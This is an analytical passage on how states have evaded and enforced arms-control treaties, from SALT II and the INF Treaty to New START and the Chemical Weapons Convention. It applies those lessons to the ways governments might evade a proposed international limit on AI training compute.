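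One more bomber equipped with cruise missiles would put the United States over SALT II's limit of 1,320 such bombers and multiple-warhead missiles. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Poindexter warned Reagan that crossing the limit just before the November elections would make it a partisan issue, and that waiting would bring "no significant military penalties". The bomber, the 131st equipped with cruise missiles, landed at a base in Texas on 28 November, after the elections, and put the United States over the limit by one.

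Reagan's charge over the SS-25 missile was probably right, but his charge that the Soviet Union had too many launchers was weaker. The Heritage Foundation claimed that the Soviet Union exceeded a ceiling of 2,250 by at least 250, but that ceiling would have applied only if SALT II had come into force. The administration instead used 2,504, the Soviet total when the treaty was signed, and said that the Soviet Union was slightly above it. According to a news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, even that claim depended on counting old bombers that the Soviet Union said it had converted into tankers. The report quoted an American official who called his government's findings a "political document".

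In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which the State Department later published, Reagan called Soviet noncompliance the "primary reason" for his decision to abandon the SALT II limits, and he rejected a "double standard" in which only the United States complied. He had considered SALT II fatally flawed from the start, so the violations gave him a reason to drop limits he already disliked. Neither the extra American bomber nor the Soviet SS-25 missile broke a treaty in force.

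The American decision achieved little as a punishment. A Soviet spokesman said that "nothing fatal" would happen to his country's security and that there was no hurry to respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SALT Violation Will Hurt Talks, Kremlin Asserts*. The Soviet Union kept the SS-25. Mikhail Gorbachev called the decision a "major mistake" that would make new agreements harder, but he signed the INF Treaty about a year later.

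### How long detection and response took

The table below counts a violation as detected when another party had evidence good enough to act on, even if it had suspicions earlier. The response time runs from detection to the outcome.

| Case | Began | Detected | Public accusation | Outcome | Years to detect | Years to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German army above 100,000 men | 1920 | 1920 | 1920 | Germany cut it under threat of occupation, 1921 | 0 | 1 |
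| German bases in the Soviet Union | 1922 | 1926 | 1926 | No Allied action; Germany closed them in 1933 | 4 | None |
| Italy's overweight Zara-class cruisers | 1931 | 1936 | None | Tolerated | 5 | None |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1989 | 1984, on suspicion | Russia ordered an end in 1992; never fully verified | 14 | 3 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981–82 | 1983 | 1984 | Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it, 1989 | 1–2 | 6 |
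| SS-25 missile | 1983 | 1983 | 1984 | United States dropped SALT II, 1986; missile stayed | 0 | 3 |
| North Korea's false nuclear declaration | 1992 | 1992 | 1993 | Nuclear freeze in return for aid, 1994; collapsed in 2002 | 0 | 2 |
| RS-24 missile | 2007 | 2007 | None | Tolerated | 0 | None |
| 9M729 missile | 2008 | 2011 | 2014 | United States left the INF Treaty, 2019; missile stayed | 3 | 8 |

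Other states took a median of about a year and a half to detect a violation. They usually noticed large or openly tested items within two years, but the median was four years in the five cases where a government relied on secrecy or false figures (the German bases, the Italian cruisers, the biological weapons, the North Korean declaration and the 9M729). The real figure is probably higher, because the table leaves out violations that nobody found in time, such as most of Japan's false tonnage.

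Other governments acted in six of the nine cases. In those six, the median time to the outcome was three years from detection and about five years from the start of the violation. Responding took longer than detecting in all of these cases except the Soviet biological programme. With so few cases, the medians are only rough guides, but they support Iklé's view that the hardest part often begins after detection.

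### When violators backed down

The Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar after the United States presented clear evidence and said, in August 1988, that it could not conclude a strategic arms treaty while the radar existed. Gorbachev wanted that treaty, and once he agreed to dismantle the radar, the Americans relaxed their condition and asked only for reasonable progress before signing. Podvig and Woolf stress that both governments knew what they were arguing about, even while they disagreed about whether the radar was a violation.

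The radar was also easy to give up, because it was unfinished and had limited military value. The SS-25 was a working mobile missile that the Soviet armed forces valued, and Moscow kept it. Krasnoyarsk is therefore encouraging evidence that pressure can work, but it doesn't show that the same pressure would make a state give up an important weapon.

In the 9M729 dispute, the United States and Russia never agreed on the basic facts, and the United States had no new treaty to offer that Russia wanted. Some Obama administration officials recognised that no new agreement would win enough support at home while the dispute lasted, but Russia's leaders had little interest in negotiating one with them.

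The biological weapons case shows that good evidence of cheating and an agreement the cheater wants are not enough if the accuser does not make the agreement conditional on ending the cheating. By 1990 the United States and Britain had a defector's detailed account of the Soviet programme, and Gorbachev still wanted the strategic arms treaty. But the United States signed the treaty in July 1991 without requiring that the programme end first. The order to stop came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

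Germany backed down in 1920 and 1921 because it feared invasion. Few accusers can threaten to invade a major power, least of all one with nuclear weapons.

### Whether enforcement can work

Koch and colleagues studied the Versailles treaty, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea, and found that the threat of a response prevented none of the violations. Only the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended in a peaceful return to compliance. They blame politics more than poor monitoring. The violator usually cared more about the weapon than the other states cared about the limit, and those states grew tired of enforcing it, disagreed with each other or came to want better relations with the violator. Britain and France knew about many German violations when they withdrew their inspectors, so better intelligence would not have changed much.

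Their choice of cases makes enforcement look worse than it is. All four involve known violations, so they cannot show how often fear of a response deterred other states from cheating. The authors acknowledge this but answer that agreements nobody has violated are very rare. Iraq also fits their argument badly. It had destroyed most of its banned weapons soon after the 1991 war, under inspections and sanctions, so the 2003 invasion followed a failure to verify compliance more than a failure to enforce it.

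Podvig and Woolf reply that a treaty can survive without reliable punishment if it leaves enough room for error. American and Soviet negotiators tried to make sure that each side would detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. With thousands of warheads on each side, one illegal radar could not change the balance. The United States could spend six years demanding its removal while staying in the ABM Treaty, and could later ignore the RS-24, because the treaties involved still limited far more important forces.

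Germany's conduct in the 1920s is the best example of how tolerating small breaches can be dangerous. Few of its violations mattered much on their own, and the British treated most of them as minor, but together the violations preserved the officers, designs and factories that Hitler used to rearm. A government that tolerates small breaches therefore needs to track their combined effect.

Podvig and Woolf's argument also depends on timing. A treaty can survive a violation only if the other parties can discover it and respond before the violator gains a serious advantage. In the six cases where governments acted, the median delay was five years. That was short enough for a radar that could not have changed the nuclear balance, but it would have been too long in Germany, where Hitler went from secret rearmament to openly remilitarising the Rhineland in just over three years.

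## Treaties that were mostly kept, and why

Between 1987 and 2010 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed missile treaties that required them to give up modern weapons under each other's inspection, and for decades both sides mostly did. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also destroyed every stock they declared, although Syria, and very probably Russia, had weapons they did not declare.

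### The missiles of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave both sides three years to destroy every missile it banned. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, and both met the deadline. They burned, crushed or blew up most of the missiles while the other side's inspectors watched. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each that had only begun entering service in 1976.

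The complete ban made cheating easier to recognise. After the deadline, seeing a single SS-20 was enough to establish a violation, so nobody needed to count the rest. A state could still have hidden a few missiles, but test-firing them or training crews on them would have risked discovery.

In one early dispute, the United States complained in 1991 about SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, that the Soviet Union had passed to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Ford writes that the two sides eventually resolved all such problems, and that the American compliance reports for 2010 to 2013 recorded no new INF issues. But American officials had begun telling members of Congress about the 9M729 in late 2011, so a clean annual report is weaker evidence of compliance than it looks.

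### The START and New START record

The table compares the two treaties' warhead limits with the numbers that the two governments declared.

| Date | Treaty and limit | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | START, 6,000 (before the cuts) | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| December 2001 | START, 6,000 | 5,949 | 5,518 |
| March 2012 | New START, 1,550 by 2018 | 1,737 | 1,492 |
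| Spring 2022 | New START, 1,550 | 1,515 | 1,474 |
| September 2022 | New START, 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |

Part of the drop between the two treaties comes from a change in the counting rule. Both sides still met each deadline, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) confirms that they completed the New START cuts by 5 February 2018.

These treaties limited missiles, bombers and the warheads mounted on them, but none required either side to dismantle a warhead, so governments that dismantled warheads did so by choice. Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box* therefore gives the treaties too much credit when it says they shrank the world's nuclear stockpile from 69,368 warheads in 1986 to about 12,500 in 2023.

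New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and in 2011 both used all 18, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic halted inspections in March 2020. By February 2023 they had also exchanged 25,449 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons, an average of almost six a day.

Ford calls strategic nuclear arms the one area of post-Cold War arms control in which Russia consistently complied, but its compliance was more disputed than he suggests. The American compliance report for 2010 said that several START disputes were still unresolved when the treaty expired. In one, American inspectors said that the covers Russia placed over its warheads made the warheads hard to count. Russia had complaints too, including about how the United States had converted some launchers and bombers under New START.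 None of these disputes showed that either side had built a significantly larger force than the treaties allowed.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START and New START, and says these systems detected the few serious attempts to cheat. But an undetected violation would not appear in this record. The INF inspections had also ended seven years before Russia first flew the 9M729, so American intelligence found that missile without them.

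### What changed after the suspension

When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it said it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024. But it says Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.

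Such an excess would not have required a secret programme. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed one warhead fewer than the limit allowed, according to the Arms Control Association. A Borei-class submarine can carry 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, so a single boat returning from maintenance could have added 96 warheads to the count until Russia removed others elsewhere. This would have been a violation, though probably brief and harmless. With declarations and inspections, the United States could have made a better estimate, although the State Department acknowledges that some uncertainty would have remained.

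In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but Washington had not formally replied by the eve of expiry, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). On 5 February 2026 Trump called for a new treaty instead. Six days later Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did.

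The main American objection by then was to what New START left out. Thomas DiNanno complained that it did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and also wanted to restrain China's growing arsenal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) lists a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone among the weapons outside the treaty. These are reasons to want a different treaty, but they don't show that Russia cheated on New START's limits.

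### How the rules made evasion harder

START closed SALT I's loophole for multiple warheads by assigning a number of warheads to each type of missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A Soviet SS-18, for example, counted as ten warheads even if it carried fewer. Counting SS-18 silos by satellite could therefore give a good estimate of the warhead total, and a state gained nothing under the treaty by claiming that some missiles were half empty.

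The rule was easy to check but not very accurate. START also undercounted the weapons on bombers, because the negotiators wanted to favour slower weapons that were less useful for a surprise attack. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles usually counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20. New START counted the warheads actually mounted on each missile, which was more accurate but required inspectors to look under the nose cone. New START undercounted bombers' weapons even more, because it counted each bomber as one warhead.

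START had tests for whether a missile was a new type, which dealt with missiles that had only been renamed. New START also provided for weapons that did not yet exist when the parties signed it. Two new Russian systems, the Sarmat missile and the Avangard glide vehicle, came under its limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. But either side could dispute whether the treaty applied to a novel weapon, so Russia's underwater drone stayed out.

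Exhibitions guarded against redefinition by requiring a state to show inspectors a physical difference if it wanted them to treat a weapon as a new type or stop counting it. In New START's first year, Russia exhibited the RS-24 missile and its launcher, according to the U.S. State Department. The United States exhibited a B-1B bomber converted to carry only conventional weapons and a missile submarine converted to carry conventional cruise missiles. An exhibition did not always persuade the other side, as Russia's objection to the American conversions shows.

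New START required each side to declare where its missiles and bombers were and to give each one a unique serial number, so that hidden weapons would be easier to find. A missile found at an undeclared site, or with a serial number missing from the database, would have been evidence of cheating even if the totals looked right.

Inspectors then checked the declarations. They announced their arrival at least 32 hours ahead but named the base only after landing. The host then had to stop missiles from leaving that base. At the base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover each warhead to hide its design, but the inspectors could still count them.

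The treaty allowed up to ten of these warhead counts a year. Suppose Russia had 450 deployed missiles and secretly put extra warheads on 90 of them, or one in five. Inspectors choosing at random would have a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year. If Russia overloaded only nine, or one in fifty, the chance would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The inspections were therefore good at deterring large violations but not small ones, which mattered little because each side had about 1,500 deployed warheads.

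### A list and a general rule for chemical weapons

Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States almost 28,000. The eight members had destroyed all of it by 7 July 2023, observed by inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against attack, and the type and quantity it holds fit that purpose. An annex also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which mainly determine what a state must routinely declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit.

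The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion banned Novichok nerve agents as weapons even before they were listed in its schedules. An American compliance report first mentioned the agents in January 1993, the day after the convention opened for signature. Ford writes that the report noted published claims about a new Russian nerve agent, which the United States could not confirm. Member states did not add the agents to the schedules until November 2019, almost 27 years later. Until then, the routine rules for the most dangerous listed agents, including a cap of one tonne per country, did not apply to Novichok, so a laboratory could have made small amounts for supposedly protective research without declaring them.

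Governments had a legitimate reason to leave the agents off the list, since publishing their formulas could have helped others make them. But lists also go out of date quickly. In 2020 the OPCW found that the substance used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the list. Russia denied involvement. If the ban had covered only listed chemicals, a chemist could have evaded it by slightly changing a molecule.

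Banning chlorine outright would be impractical because water treatment and much of the chemical industry depend on it, and it appears on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules. But the convention still prohibits using it as a weapon, so Syrian government forces violated the convention when they dropped chlorine on towns, as international investigators found they had.

The general rule determines whether an act is legal, but inspectors still have to detect it. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Investigators later blamed its government for further sarin and chlorine attacks. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites connected with the chemical programme, far more than his government had declared.

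The evidence against Russia is less complete. The United States judged Russia's declarations incomplete in 2003 and 2005, but in 2010 it reported only that it could not tell whether they were complete. In 2020 it concluded that Russia had an undeclared chemical weapons programme, citing the 2018 Novichok attack in England. Russia denies this. The OPCW confirmed which agent poisoned the victims but did not investigate who was responsible. But Britain has a strong case against Russian military intelligence officers, and the agent's high purity suggests that it came from a capable laboratory.

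The convention lets any member request a challenge inspection to look for hidden stocks at any site in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. No member is known to have requested one. Governments may fear that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty state, or that other states would retaliate with their own requests.

### Which technologies states can limit

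In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer a broader explanation of why missiles have been easier to limit than germs, based on two features of a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how deeply it is embedded in the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might learn.

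They apply these two tests to 24 technologies. Some changed over time and count more than once, which makes 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970 (2 cases): few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships, tanks, aircraft (16 cases): agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear material, chemical weapons (6 cases): agreements possible with close inspection or a narrow ban | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 (5 cases): almost no agreements |

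Chemical weapons don't fit neatly into this table, because armies have little use for them but the chemical industry supplies almost everyone. Companies accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention but pressed for limits on those inspections to protect their trade secrets.

Rockets are the most persuasive example. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted inspectors at both space and missile sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s most land-based missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open pads. American analysts could now tell them apart, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections in the SALT talks. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change in the rockets mattered apart from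 improvements in satellite cameras.

By contrast, talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. As spacecraft became able to approach and dock with one another, repair vehicles became harder to tell from weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

The theory is better at explaining whether states can reach an agreement than whether they will keep it. Warships were easy to recognise, and the naval powers agreed to limit them, but several governments lied about tonnage for years. Biotechnology is in the worst group, but states still banned biological weapons, and the Soviet Union then broke the ban on an enormous scale. Vaynman and Volpe classified most of these technologies when they already knew the outcomes, which makes the theory appear to fit better than it would in a forecast.

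Governments can also change how recognisable a weapon is. The red box on Russia's RS-24 container, the serial numbers and the exhibitions created differences that inspectors could check. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst group, but they treat the technology's features as more fixed than this history suggests.

### Did these treaties ask for anything difficult?

Some scholars argue that states keep arms treaties because the treaties demand little, and parts of this record support that view. In March 2012 Russia was already 58 warheads below a New START limit that it did not have to meet until 2018. Some of the American cuts under the treaty removed empty silos and retired bombers from the count. Congress ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. Syria, which agreed to give up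 its chemical weapons only under threat, kept cheating.

Negotiators also leave out activities when they cannot agree on how to check them. In early 1963, according to War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, so the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. The treaty has a good record partly because it left those tests out.

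The INF Treaty does not fit well with the argument that states keep treaties that require only token reductions. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including the SS-23, which its generals said had too short a range for the treaty to cover. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the treaty, but much of his military did not want those cuts. START also required more than token reductions, since both sides had to cut the warheads counted under the treaty by over 40%.

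Russia kept to New START's limits while it developed and deployed the 9M729 missile in violation of the INF Treaty. It may have treated the two treaties differently because it wanted an intermediate-range missile and did not need more long-range warheads. But New START also had inspections, while those under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, so this comparison alone cannot show which difference mattered more.

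The last years of New START help separate the two explanations. Inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia stopped providing data in 2023, yet the United States saw no large increase above the limits, so inspections were evidently not the only thing holding Russia back. Satellites still monitored its bases, and the United States had spare warheads it could mount on existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned in 2026 that Russia might win a race to add warheads. Each side therefore had something to lose if the other stopped complying.

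Lavrov's promise to stay within the limits only while the United States did reflects this interest fairly well. Russia preferred a limit on both sides to an arms race, though it did not want a low limit for its own sake. The objection is that this preference proves the treaty changed nothing. But without an agreement, each government might have built more weapons because it expected the other to.

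## How a state could evade a limit on AI

No treaty limits the development of AI, so any account of how a state might evade one has to rely on proposals. The most detailed public draft is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts this development, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. But their draft contains definitions, thresholds and exemptions, which states disputed in earlier treaties.

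### What an agreement might limit

The draft mainly limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover training runs of a size that companies have already carried out. The European Union and California also have compute thresholds, at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, but crossing them only triggers safety and reporting duties.

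An agreement could also limit hardware. The draft requires states to register all but the smallest groups of AI chips, provides for tracking new chips from the factory onward, and allows a cap on annual production.

Limits on what a model can do would be more direct, and Scher and colleagues would prefer them. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they think a dangerous model should never be created.

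Finally, governments could limit military uses. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Without a text, the two governments could later disagree about what they promised.

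### The gap in the cluster definition

The MIRI draft requires states to declare every "covered chip cluster", which the current text defines as a set of chips with "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed this threshold by accident. The draft estimates that 16 of these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

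The original definition did not mention memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* reported in April 2026 that this omission had left a gap for distributed training, in which many small sites share the work and exchange results over the internet. Each site could stay below the registration limit while the whole network exceeded the training limit. If inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it was part of a network.

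A state that used this gap would be breaking the agreement, although MIRI calls the gap "a sort of loophole". The original definition already covered chips "networked to perform workloads together", and another article prohibits splitting up chips to avoid registration. But the other parties would struggle to prove the violation.

The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Large models need a lot of memory, so an evader would have to spread the work across more clusters. MIRI claimed that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the full report published in May, keeps the fivefold figure but puts the extra cost at only about 50%, and it acknowledges that evasion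 would still be possible. MIRI's earlier statement that the change "closes" the loophole was therefore too strong. Both sets of figures are rough because they come from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond any published distributed training run.

The memory rule may help more with proving a violation than with cost. If inspectors find an unregistered site above the limit, they do not need to show what it was for, just as a single SS-20 missile was enough to prove a violation of the INF Treaty.

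A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a piece below its reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. It also presents the most sceptical view, Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This would be true if people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that most AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centres and that a handful of factories make virtually all the advanced chips, so Mueller's objection is more convincing as a prediction than as an account of the present.

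### How a fixed threshold erodes

A state could also gain by waiting. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold permits better models every year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, after t years a run at the threshold can produce a model that would have taken gᵗ times as many operations at the start. The table applies this formula to the draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

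| Improvement per year | Gain after two years | Original run that a legal run would match (FLOP) | Threshold needed to keep the original limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2.25x | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 3x | 9x | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 6x | 36x | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 60x | 3,600x | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

If training became 6x more efficient each year, after two years a legal run would match one about as large as that of Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. The limit on unregistered clusters would have to shrink too. Over those two years, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about two if efficiency grew 3x a year, and to less than half a chip at 6x, so states would have to register individual chips.

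The rate is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues use 3x a year, while Barnett cites estimates from 3x to 60x. The 1.5x row is Rahman's assumption for a world where an agreement restricts AI research, and nobody has tested it. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, roughly two years of progress at the average rate.

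The draft would address this by restricting research and letting the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. But an emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the council's first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. If its laboratories benefited from the old threshold, either government could use its veto to restore it without breaking any rule. The veto would probably have to stay, because neither country is likely to let an official tighten its limits without its consent.

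Limits on training also miss some of the computation that makes a model useful. Developers can improve a finished model with post-training. The draft caps this at 10²³ FLOP per run, but its definitions leave unclear whether several runs on the same model count together. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by counting cumulative computation.

Developers can also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it. The draft doesn't count this computation, known as inference, toward any threshold. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model can do AI research, a state could use it to find more efficient algorithms without a large training run, and the threshold would become ineffective faster. A training limit would then resemble SALT I, which limited launchers but not the number of warheads.

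Scher and colleagues' draft lets states keep running existing models because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that those models could speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. The draft depends heavily on that judgement, which is now more than a year old. Scher and Thiergart had already warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that governments might eventually need to coordinate on post-training and inference as well.

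### Chips designed to fit under a limit

A company can quickly design around a numerical limit, as Nvidia did with American export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that had both a processing score (which combines speed with numerical precision) of at least 4,800 and a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a connection speed of 400. It later made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, in a run of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that would have broken the MIRI draft's ban.

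In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection test and added lower limits, one of which began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. It was slow at training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running already-trained models. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

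It reversed that policy within months. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, whose processing score is almost seven times that of the H20. VOA reports that the United States has permitted some sales under licence.

China had never accepted the controls and Nvidia followed them openly, so none of this was cheating on an agreement. The first gap stayed open for a year even though the United States could change the rule on its own. Closing a gap in a treaty would also require the consent of the country using it. Chip designers would probably treat any limit as a target, as navies did with the 10,000-ton maximum for cruisers.

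The controls also applied to where a chip was shipped more than to who used it, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips in another country even if it could not import them. The MIRI draft deals with this by requiring monitoring of how states use their chips as well as who owns them, but that monitoring could not cover data centres in countries that refused to join.

### Training, safety work and military sites

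States could also dispute which category an activity belongs to. The draft allows 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new model but only 10²³ for further training of a model that predates the agreement. A developer might therefore claim that a model was new when it was largely an old one. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had the opposite incentive, to present its SS-25 missile as a version of an older one, because it had already used its allowance for a new type.

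The hard case is distillation, in which developers train a new model on the answers of an older one. The new model has its own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it acquires some of the older model's abilities without repeating the computation that produced them. The draft does not specify whether any of that computation should count toward the new model's total.

The line between research and deployment is also unclear. Companies regularly retrain the models that their customers use, and a government could describe a substantial improvement as maintenance or a safety fix. The draft's technical body may authorise exceptions, including for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe. These exceptions would let useful work continue, but they depend on the purpose of the work, much as the ABM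 Treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars depended on the purpose of the radar. As a safeguard, the draft requires a state to get approval first, which the ABM Treaty did not.

A state could evade a limit by disguising a military site as civilian or a civilian site as military. The Soviet Union disguised weapons laboratories as civilian institutes, but under the MIRI draft a state might prefer to call a data centre military, because the draft allows "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" at sites that matter to national security. Scher and colleagues include this provision because armies and intelligence agencies may refuse any monitoring of their computers. It may be necessary to get an agreement, but it would give both the United States and China a place to hide a forbidden training run.

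If an agreement instead limited military uses, a state would have a reason to call its systems civilian, or to claim that people still controlled them. If an officer had ten seconds to approve a target that a machine had chosen, governments could disagree about whether the approval was human control or a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

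The United States and China do not yet use the same name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to call it "super intelligence". The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Days earlier, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) had used the term "AI", and *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune) reports that China's statement after the summit called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

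The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while the MIRI draft defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. This difference does no harm in a dialogue that sets no limits. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a channel for reporting serious incidents. In a treaty, the meaning of the term could determine what the limits covered. A government could accept a ban on super intelligence as the MIRI draft defines it and insist that nothing it was building qualified.

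The MIRI draft addresses this argument by presuming that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so the other parties would not have to prove a government's intent. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such presumption, which is one reason its members have found violations so hard to establish.

### Undeclared chips and smuggling

A state that wanted to hide AI development would need chips that other governments had not counted. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it took effect. That would be legal, just as it was legal for the Soviet Union to move tanks east of the Urals before signing the CFE Treaty. The draft gives states 120 days after the agreement enters into force to register their clusters, and other governments would then have to judge whether the lists were complete.

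Smuggled chips are harder to count because they may not appear in sales and shipping records. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be more than a frontier training run needs, by Barnett's figures. But the estimate is very uncertain, and the chips probably went to many buyers.

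American prosecutors have shown that AI chips were being diverted, contrary to the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. According to prosecutors, people in the wider network relabelled chips with the name of a made-up company. On the day of the Justice Department's announcement, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

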